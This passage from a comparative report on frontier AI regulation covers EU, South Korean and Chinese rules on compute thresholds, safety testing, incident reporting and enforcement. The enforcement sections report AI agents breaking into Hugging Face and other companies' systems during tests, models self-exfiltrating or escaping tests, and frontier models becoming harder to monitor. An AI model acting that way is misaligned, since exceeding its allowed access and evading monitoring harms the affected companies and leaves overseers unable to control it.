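The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. As those improve, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may fall far enough behind to have a good case for exclusion. This partly makes up for a threshold unchanged since negotiators agreed on it in 2023. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for that year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory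 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months. The text in force in July still had 10^25. Exempting dozens of such models individually would be slow, since each needs its own reasoned decision.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII to the Act lists the criteria, including the model's size, benchmark results, access to tools and number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions "scaffolding", the software around a model that lets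 it use tools or work through long tasks. A provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

Designation is a reasonable answer to the complaint that training compute misses models that gain their ability in other ways. But officials can designate a model only once it exists and can be examined, so they get no early notice of its training run.

### What the Code of Practice adds

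Article 55 sets four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and the hardware that holds it. The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how soon a report is due.

Much of that detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, so the code is soft law, but the duties it explains are compulsory. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

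A company that signs this chapter must first write a safety framework, finishing it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The framework sets out levels of risk, the level the company will not accept, and the points during development at which the company will retest the model. The company must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

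The company then writes a model report explaining how it assessed a particular model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the AI Office must receive this report before the model goes on the market. This submission is the largest practical difference from the American laws. California's model reports are public, whereas the AI Office receives a more detailed, mostly confidential report and can question the company about it.

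The code also requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception may matter for some time because outside evaluation is, as the European Commission acknowledges, still a young field with inconsistent methods. Even so, the code goes further than Illinois, which does not require auditors to test models.

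For incidents, the code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
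| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* attributes the first two deadlines to the Act, but they bind only companies that have signed the code. Other companies must still report without undue delay, and a regulator would probably find it hard to accept much longer delays from them. The list of reportable events is broader than in the American laws. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also notes that companies must collect relevant information continuously, because evidence of what caused an incident is easily lost or overwritten before anyone notices the incident.

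The code's publication requirements are its least demanding. Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they need not do so for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The public may therefore learn more about a model from the documents California requires than from anything published under EU rules.

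Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and no leading Chinese developer was on the first list, in August 2025. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

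Kaplan had a point about the wording, since Article 55 mentions neither outside evaluators nor the two-day deadline. But Meta can depart from the code if it shows that its own methods satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests that companies that do so compare their measures with the code's, item by item, and warns them to expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

Signing the code gives a company partial protection. Until formal European technical standards replace the code, the Commission focuses on whether signatories follow it and may reduce a fine if they have. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the code complies with the Act. But the Act reserves this presumption for the formal standards.

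### One text in 27 legal systems

The EU chose a regulation, which under its founding treaties is binding and "directly applicable in all Member States", so no national parliament has to pass it. The main alternative was a directive, which sets an aim and leaves each parliament to write its own law. Having 27 national laws would have created many more chances for deliberate changes and for errors like the one New York made when it copied California's law and kept a cross-reference that no longer fitted.

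Most member states have civil-law systems, Ireland has a common-law system, and Cyprus and Malta mix the two. A directive would have left each state to write its own law, so Irish and Spanish laws could have used the same 10^25 threshold but counted different computation toward it. Because the EU chose a regulation, courts in Dublin and Madrid apply the same Article 51, and the EU's Court of Justice settles any disagreement over its meaning. The regulation has 24 equally authoritative language versions, which the court interprets together.

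Officials in different countries can apply the same regulation differently. National authorities enforce the EU's data-protection regulation, for example. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads on their cases, and its counterparts elsewhere have often criticised its pace. But only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a provider deals with one office wherever its customers are. A provider outside the EU must usually appoint a representative inside it.

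The Commission fines providers of AI models, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure is the same in every member state, unlike the one for the AI Act's other fines. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on uses of AI, and the article on national penalties, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets courts impose the fines in states whose legal systems require it. The EU's data-protection law made the same allowance for Denmark and Estonia, where officials could not impose administrative fines.

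Few other regional bodies could bind all their members with one regulation. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations works by consensus and has published a voluntary guide to AI governance. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but it cannot pass laws for its members. It can draft conventions for them to ratify, but its convention on cybersecurity and personal data took nine years to gather the 15 ratifications it needed to take effect.

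The nearest equivalent to the EU's system is probably OHADA, an organisation of 17 mostly French-speaking African states. It issues uniform business laws that apply directly in every member state, and a common court gives the final interpretation. In principle its members could agree on a uniform act for AI models, but OHADA has no counterpart to the Commission that could investigate and fine a developer. Its members also lack the EU's bargaining power, since a company that disliked the rules could leave their markets at little cost.

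### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. Under *Article 101*, a company can be fined for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must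 send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond.

The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

The first serious test came in July 2026, before the powers took effect. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three companies. Commission officials told reporters that both developers had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Officials therefore received early information about events that a company might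 not have to report under the American definitions. It is harder to tell whether the companies informed them because of the law or because the incidents were certain to become public.

In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab 48 describes the replies from the 30 as concerning safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more specific and probably right. Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request is a preliminary step and does not mean that the Commission has found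 a violation.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about their incidents (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

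These inquiries exposed a weakness in the Act. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test. An unnamed Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped the test and affected the EU market. The Act's text partly supports each view. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But Article 52 requires notice of models that do not yet exist, and the Commission counts a model's life from the start of pre-training. A court may well accept that a provider owes notice and risk assessment for a model it intends to sell. Holding that an escape by itself brings a model under the Act would go further, and a developer facing a large fine would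 have good reason to challenge it.

### Who checks the providers' claims

Most of what the Commission knows about a model comes from its provider. The provider estimates its own compute, decides which tests to run, writes the model report and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Any outside evaluators usually work under contract to the provider.

In November 2026 three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' "self-declarations". They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including compute figures and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with its own evaluations and, if necessary, with fines and removal from the market. A month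 earlier, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had reported complaints within the EU that enforcement was too slow and had too few resources. The newsletter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI.

Virkkunen replies that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that escape control. According to Arab 48, she pointed out that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts, including on how companies should evaluate their models and how long that should take. The Commission also depends less on trust than the letter suggests, because it can demand the underlying documents, test a model itself and punish false answers.

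Virkkunen is right on paper, since no American state has comparable powers over frontier models. The critics have a better point about practice, because the threat of a fine for misleading answers will lose much of its force if the AI Office never tests a model to check the provider's results. Tax systems similarly rely on companies to file their own returns, and they work because inspectors audit some of them. Claims about compute should be the easiest to check, because chip purchases, electricity use and data-centre records leave evidence outside the company. Claims about dangerous capabilities are much harder to check, because the office would need testers about as skilled as the developer's own.

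### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world without treaties or threats. It takes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies apply EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. In the *de jure* form, other governments enact similar laws, sometimes because companies that already comply want their domestic rivals to bear the same costs. Data protection is the standard example of both. Many companies extended European privacy rights to customers elsewhere, and Brazil passed a data protection law in 2018 that closely resembles the EU's.

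Bradford expects the Brussels effect when the EU market is too large to abandon, the EU is able and willing to enforce strict rules, what it regulates cannot easily move elsewhere, and companies cannot divide their product by region. Training fits the last condition very well, because companies don't spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one model for Europe and another for everyone else. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted both forms of the effect for parts of the AI Act, though they wrote before the Act had a tier for models with systemic risk.

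The *de facto* effect differs between the three duties, and the duty to notify has hardly any. A developer that trains a model in Texas and plans to sell it in Europe must notify the European Commission, but this gives it no reason to notify anyone else.

The case for a Brussels effect is stronger for evaluation. Customers everywhere use the same weights, so tests done for the AI Office also cover the model sold in Brazil or Japan, and further training that corrects a fault corrects it for all customers. But the leading developers did not begin testing because of the EU. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before the Act was law. The code has probably added to their practices and made them more uniform. A clearer sign of a Brussels effect would be a company that first allowed outside testing after signing the code, and allowed it for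 every market.

For publication, California has more influence than the EU, because Europeans can also read the frameworks that developers post online under its law.

Companies can also withhold a model from customers in some jurisdictions, even though they cannot divide the training run by jurisdiction. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading Llama models from companies and individuals based in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about data protection, but a developer that found the AI Act too burdensome could do the same.

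The *de jure* effect on training-run rules is weaker still. The American states and South Korea all use the compute threshold from the revoked federal order, not the EU's. The EU may even have been the first to borrow from that order, since its negotiators agreed on their own compute threshold less than six weeks after President Biden signed it.

Brazil's bill, PL 2338/2023, is the most likely case of direct copying from the EU rules. A commission of jurists prepared the first version by December 2022, before the EU had settled its rules for general-purpose models, and it contained no systemic-risk tier. The text that the Senate passed in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies adds one, with separate duties for developers of general-purpose and generative systems with "systemic risk". Before release, they must describe the system, document their tests and the remaining risks, and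 publish a summary of the training data. The timing and the training-data summary both suggest that the drafters worked from the European text.

Brazil's Senate kept the name of the EU's systemic-risk tier and some of its paperwork but changed the content considerably. In the EU, systemic risk begins with capabilities at the frontier, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have them. The Brazilian definition refers to significant effects on individual and social rights and has no compute threshold. Developers make a preliminary assessment of their own systems, and no one has to notify an authority of a training run, so Brazilian officials don't get the early notice that European officials do.

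Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that follows the EU's general approach but omits this tier. The law took effect in March 2026 and sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, largely by their use and the harm they could do. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of any high or medium classification before putting the system into use. This duty concerns finished systems, and the size of a training run does not trigger it, even at 10^26 FLOP.

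Both countries therefore borrowed more from the EU's rules on uses of AI than from its rules on training. This is sensible for a government with no frontier developer on its territory. A ministry in Hanoi can inspect a hospital's diagnostic software, but it would receive few notices of frontier training runs and would need scarce specialists to act on them. The EU also hosts few frontier developers, but access to its market is valuable enough that foreign developers will answer its regulators' questions.

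## South Korea: a national AI statute with a training threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, three weeks after California's SB 53. The National Assembly had passed it in December 2024 with votes from both main parties, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Much of the Act promotes the AI industry by supporting research, training data, data centres and start-ups. Its regulatory chapter covers three kinds of AI. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are using it and label what it produces. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, which can seriously affect people in fields such as lending, hiring and medicine, must manage its risks and have people supervise it. Article 32 adds safety duties for systems trained with a very large amount of compute.

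The Act places these duties on "AI business operators", a term that covers both developers and companies that build products on someone else's model. The EU's law gives each group its own obligations. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, regards this as a major difference between the two laws.

### The figure is in a decree

Article 32 covers systems whose total training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. President Lee Jae-myung, Yoon's elected successor, signed that decree, No. 36053, the day before the Act took effect.

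Published accounts of the decree contradict each other. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital laws, the signed text dropped the safety provisions of earlier drafts and only set starting dates, repealed an older regulation and reorganised a committee. But the entry cites only the decree's Supplementary Provisions, the closing articles where Korean legislation puts such matters. A second Digital Policy Alert entry mentions an appendix listing digital medical devices, which a decree limited to those matters would hardly need.

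The evidence that the decree contains a compute threshold is much more specific. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, goes through the decree in force article by article and places the threshold in Article 24. The US International Trade Administration's guide for exporters, *South Korea AI Basic Act*, describes the same rule. The database entry probably mistook the closing provisions for the whole decree.

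Under Article 24, a system is covered only if it meets three conditions together:

- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP in total;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it is likely to have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) explains that the first draft, of September 2025, combined the compute figure with criteria that the science minister would announce later. The final decree sets out the second and third conditions itself. Since the Act mentions only compute, these conditions can only reduce the number of systems covered. A system that uses the most advanced technology in January may also no longer do so by December, and its operator could then claim that Article 32 has stopped applying.

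The government amended the decree in July 2026. The changes listed in Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) concern public purchasing, research institutes and help for people who have difficulty using AI, and none of them alters the threshold.

### What an operator must do and submit

Article 32 requires the operator to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The operator must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act sets no deadline for this and leaves the details to a third layer of rules, a ministerial notice.

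The ministry published a draft of that notice in 2026. The draft adds a duty to report incidents, which the table shows alongside the duties in the Act. The reporting periods in the table come from comments that the trade group BSA (2026) sent to the ministry in August, when the notice was still a draft.

| What the operator does | Where the duty comes from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies, assesses and reduces risks | Article 32 | Throughout the system's life |
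| Runs a system for monitoring and handling incidents | Article 32 | Throughout the system's life |
| Submits the results of both to the minister | Article 32 | No date in the Act |
| Reports that an incident has happened | Draft notice | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Reports its first response | Draft notice | Within 7 days of the first report |
| Reports the cause, the damage, remaining risks and plans to prevent a repeat | Draft notice | Within 15 days of the first report |

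Article 32 does not require notice of a planned training run, so the ministry may learn of a system only when its operator submits results. The operator assesses its own system and does not have to use an outside evaluator. It also does not have to publish a safety framework, although operators of high-impact AI must post the main points of their risk plans online. Of the three duties compared here (notification, evaluation and publication), South Korea has therefore adopted only evaluation.

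The draft defines an incident broadly, as any case in which a fault or similar problem in an AI system harms someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or seriously endangers the public. Unlike the American state laws, it would probably cover a model that broke into a company's database and copied customer records, because the South Korean constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right.

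BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objects to this breadth. The constitution also lists equality, choice of occupation, free expression and property among the fundamental rights, so companies might report every inaccurate answer. Worse, the group argues, a company could assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. BSA wants the definition limited to death, serious injury and major property damage. That would give operators a clearer test, but it would also create the main gap found in the American laws, under which the theft of a model's weights goes unreported until somebody is harmed. BSA also calls the 24-hour deadline out of line with foreign rules, although California has the same deadline when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

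Its objection about fine-tuning is stronger. The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning, except computation that made no substantial contribution to performance. It then places the full duties on any operator whose "substantial modification" brings a system within Article 32. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a customer fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10^24:

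9.5 × 10^25 + 0.6 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP

The total is now above the threshold. If the other two conditions are met and the modification counts as "substantial", which the draft does not define, the customer must assess risks from the model's whole life. It must do so even though it contributed 6 per cent of the computation and may never have seen the original training data or test results. The original developer has no duties under Article 32, because its own model was below the threshold. In the EU the same customer would not become a provider, because its modification used less than a third of the original compute. BSA would make the customer responsible only for risks that its own changes create. That seems right, though someone would still need to be responsible for risks from the original training, which used the other 94 per cent of the computation.

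### No covered model and few fines

The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported in January 2026 that the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. The compute condition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Maldonado estimates that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 FLOP almost a year earlier. Officials may have doubted such estimates, which developers rarely confirm, or decided that the largest models failed one of the other conditions. The second explanation became harder to defend in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

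South Korea has no equivalent of the EU's procedure for designating a model by name, so a developer can come under Article 32 without any official saying so. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, which officials have said they may extend. The duties apply during this period, but the ministry defers fines and, more importantly, investigations. According to the International Trade Administration, the ministry makes exceptions for serious social harm, such as deaths or human-rights violations. Companies with questions can call a help desk.

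Even after the grace period, a company cannot be fined directly for breaching Article 32. Choi lists three offences that carry a fine: failing to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, failing to appoint a required local representative, and disobeying an order from the minister to stop or correct something. A developer that submits no risk assessment could therefore be fined only if it also disobeyed an order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, a fiftieth of California's maximum for a single violation. An order to suspend a service is a much greater threat to a large developer. Cooley, an American law firm, says the ministry can issue one when safety is at risk.

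Critics disagree about whether the Act is too strict or too lenient. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation and argues for judging companies by how their systems perform. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reports the opposite complaint that the rules for high-impact AI cover too little and the penalties come too late. In March 2026 the ministry set up a group of academics, companies and civic organisations to review the Act. BSA, which is taking part, expects the group to reconsider the compute threshold and asked the ministry to delay the notice until the review ended. In November, a Seoul lawyer quoted by 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, said it was still unclear who had to carry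 out which duties.

### Foreign companies and their representatives

The Act applies to AI outside South Korea if it affects users or markets inside the country. It therefore covers a model trained in Texas and sold in Seoul, even if the developer has no staff in South Korea.

A foreign operator without an address or place of business in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it meets any one of four tests:

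- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year;
- revenue of at least 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) from AI services in that year;
- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of that year;
- a fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

The press report *Could you be fined for AI content?* (Cho, 2026) describes the second test as revenue earned in South Korea, but the ministry's draft and Shin & Kim both refer to revenue from AI services. Officials told Cho that the duty would probably apply to only a handful of global companies. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as meeting the criteria.

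The representative submits the Article 32 results on the company's behalf, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and helps with the safety measures for such systems. None of the four tests refers to training compute. A laboratory that trained a very large model but had few Korean users and little revenue could therefore come under Article 32 with nobody in the country for officials to contact.

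The draft version of the fourth test would have covered any company that the ministry asked for documents after an incident. The final version covers a company only after it has been fined, so it will seldom apply while the ministry defers fines.

### What South Korea borrowed

The clearest official evidence of borrowing concerns the threshold. In its November 2025 *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, the Ministry of Science and ICT explained that it had chosen the figure "considering overseas regulatory trends", and gave the American 10^26 standard as its example. An attached summary compared the EU's 10^25 with California's 10^26. The ministry therefore knew of both figures and chose 10^26, which covers fewer models.

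South Korea's draft of 8 September 2025 already contained the 10^26 threshold, three weeks before California's SB 53 became law. The only American rule to have used that figure by then was the revoked federal order. South Korea therefore took its threshold from a rule that was no longer in force, and SB 53 was enacted in time to support the choice.

The American order had used the threshold to trigger reports on current and planned training. In South Korea it triggers risk assessment and incident handling, which are closer to the duties in Article 55 of the EU's Act. Choi, a law professor who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, writes that the Korean Act drew its concepts and duties from international discussions, including the EU Act, and also considered the American preference for self-regulation. He does not trace its Article 32 to a particular European article.

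Other similarities are weaker evidence of borrowing. The Act's definition of an AI system, as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), closely resembles the EU's. But both resemble the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes South Korea, so the wording could have come from the EU or the OECD. A commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, also finds parallels with Canada's unsuccessful AI bill, which used the term "high-impact" where the EU uses "high-risk". The Act's sources are also harder to trace because the Assembly combined 19 bills from many drafters. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists five from the governing party, twelve from the opposition and two from both.

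South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024, before the Act passed. SPRi, a Korean software-policy institute, studied the British, American and Japanese safety institutes to work out what a Korean one should do. The government also hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, where leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, but the Act did not make that promise legally binding.

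The EU also requires local representatives, but the Korean tests for who must appoint one come from domestic law. Since 2019, a Korean law on online services has required foreign internet companies to appoint a local agent, using the same thresholds of 1 trillion won, 10 billion won and one million daily users. That law also had the test, based on requests for documents after an incident, that the final AI decree replaced.

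None of this was learning in the sense policy diffusion researchers use, because the American threshold had produced no results that the ministry could cite. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister, described the approach to reporters as "the most basic level of global consensus", which suggests that the ministry wanted to stay close to other governments. Officials also called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first, which is hard to accept because the EU's had applied since August 2025 and California's since 1 January.

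### Whether a rule keeps its meaning when it moves

Legal scholars have debated for half a century what carries over when one country copies another's law. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, argued in *Legal Transplants* (1974) that rules move easily, even between very different societies, and that most legal change comes from borrowing, because lawyers prefer a rule with some authority behind it to one they have to invent. European countries, for example, built much of their private law from Roman texts written for an ancient, slave-owning empire. From this, Watson concluded that law cannot be closely tied to the society around it.

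Pierre Legrand rejected this in *The Impossibility of 'Legal Transplants'* (1997). He argued that a rule consists of its words and the meaning that judges, officials and citizens give them, which comes from their own history and habits of thought. A legislature can copy the words, but local readers will give them a new meaning, which makes it a different rule. Watson accepted that a rule may work differently in its new home, so the two disagree partly about what counts as "the rule". The disagreement still matters for predicting how a borrowed law will work, because the foreign original is a useful guide if Watson is right but may be misleading if Legrand is.

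Daniel Berkowitz, Katharina Pistor and Jean-François Richard studied part of the question statistically in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003). They compared 49 countries, separating those that had developed their own legal systems from those that had received one from abroad. They called a receiving country receptive if it had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, for instance because many had emigrated from the law's country of origin. They classified all other receiving countries as unreceptive.

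To measure how well each legal system worked, they combined five ratings, each from 0 to 10, using a statistical method that gives more weight to ratings that account for more of the variation between countries:

Legality = 0.58 × rule of law + 0.50 × absence of corruption + 0.38 × efficiency of the courts + 0.38 × security of contracts with the state + 0.35 × security from expropriation

The highest possible legality score is about 21.9. How a country had received its law explained its score better than whether that law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Unreceptive countries scored lower, a pattern called the transplant effect. Legality was in turn strongly associated with national income.

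The study has clear limits. Several of its ratings record the opinions of business-risk analysts, who may think better of a country's courts if the country is already rich. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which countries had adapted their law. And they studied whole legal systems, most of them received generations ago, so the results are weak evidence about a single threshold in its first year. Much else matters too. South Korea, one of the 49 countries studied, received modern civil law largely under Japanese colonial rule, an unpromising start by the study's criteria, but still became a rich democracy.

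The Korean record so far supports Watson on how legal text moves between countries. An American training threshold entered a Korean decree in a little over two years, although the two countries have different legal traditions and the original rule had lapsed in the meantime. Legrand is the better guide to the rule's effect, which would have been hard to predict from the American rule alone. In America, the threshold determined which training runs companies had to report to officials in advance, and it now determines which companies must comply with three state laws. In South Korea, the same threshold is one of three conditions for a different duty, and the ministry entered the first year believing that no model in the world met all three.

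But Legrand's explanation, that legal culture changes a rule's meaning, fits the record less well. Korean officials changed this rule openly, saying they wanted to keep regulation to a minimum while the industry grew. In the same legal culture, ministers with other priorities could have set 10^25 as the only condition.

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard would presumably count South Korea as a receptive borrower this time. Its own parliament chose the law, and the ministry held more than 70 rounds of consultation on the first draft of the decree alone. Their findings suggest that such a law should work better than one copied without changes. There is no evidence yet that it does. South Korea's main adaptation was to add conditions that, in the ministry's view, meant Article 32 applied to no one.

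## China: filing and testing of generative AI services

China had binding national rules for generative AI before the United States or the European Union did. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, three months before President Biden's order. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* shows that the rules are based on older Chinese laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. The rules have no compute threshold and apply when a company offers a service to the public.

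### From a finished model to a public service

The Interim Measures cover services that provide AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The first draft, from April 2023, had no such exemption.

Article 17 also requires the provider of any service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to assess the service's security and file with the CAC. That description is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot. The provider tests the service, writes a report and sends it to the CAC's office in its province, along with its user agreement, list of blocked keywords and test questions. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the service. If satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC for a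 decision.

The Chinese term for this procedure, *bei'an*, means placing something on record, and in many fields officials only record that the papers have arrived. Here the service can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing, so the filing is in practice a licence. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were putting long lists of questions to companies' models, and that the process could take months. The CAC had accepted 302 services by the end of that year. A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the provincial office.

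### The tests and their pass marks

Most of the detail on how to assess a service, which the measures omit, is in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It developed from a technical document of February 2024, which AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. The "T" marks a recommended standard, so a company may in principle use other methods. But according to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, and a company that ignored it would have to persuade the CAC in some other way.

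CSET's translation of the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), lists the organisations that drafted the requirements. They include the national cyber-emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, so several of the companies that take the tests helped to write them.

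The standard names 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of the state, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

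A developer must sample each source of training data before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must also filter all the data before training. The assessment then checks the data and the model as follows.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
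| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

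If an assessor finds a listed risk in 93 of a model's answers to 1,000 questions, the model scores 90.7 per cent and passes. It must then refuse at least 285 of the 300 questions in the fifth test and no more than 15 of the 300 in the sixth. The sixth test prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse everything political. Its questions must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so the model has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

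The 90 per cent mark applies to what the model produces before any other software processes it. A developer therefore can't rely on a filter that deletes bad answers before they reach the user, and has to train the model itself to avoid them. The developer also has reason to aim well above 90 per cent, because a model whose true rate was exactly 90 per cent would fail about half the time when tested on 1,000 randomly drawn questions.

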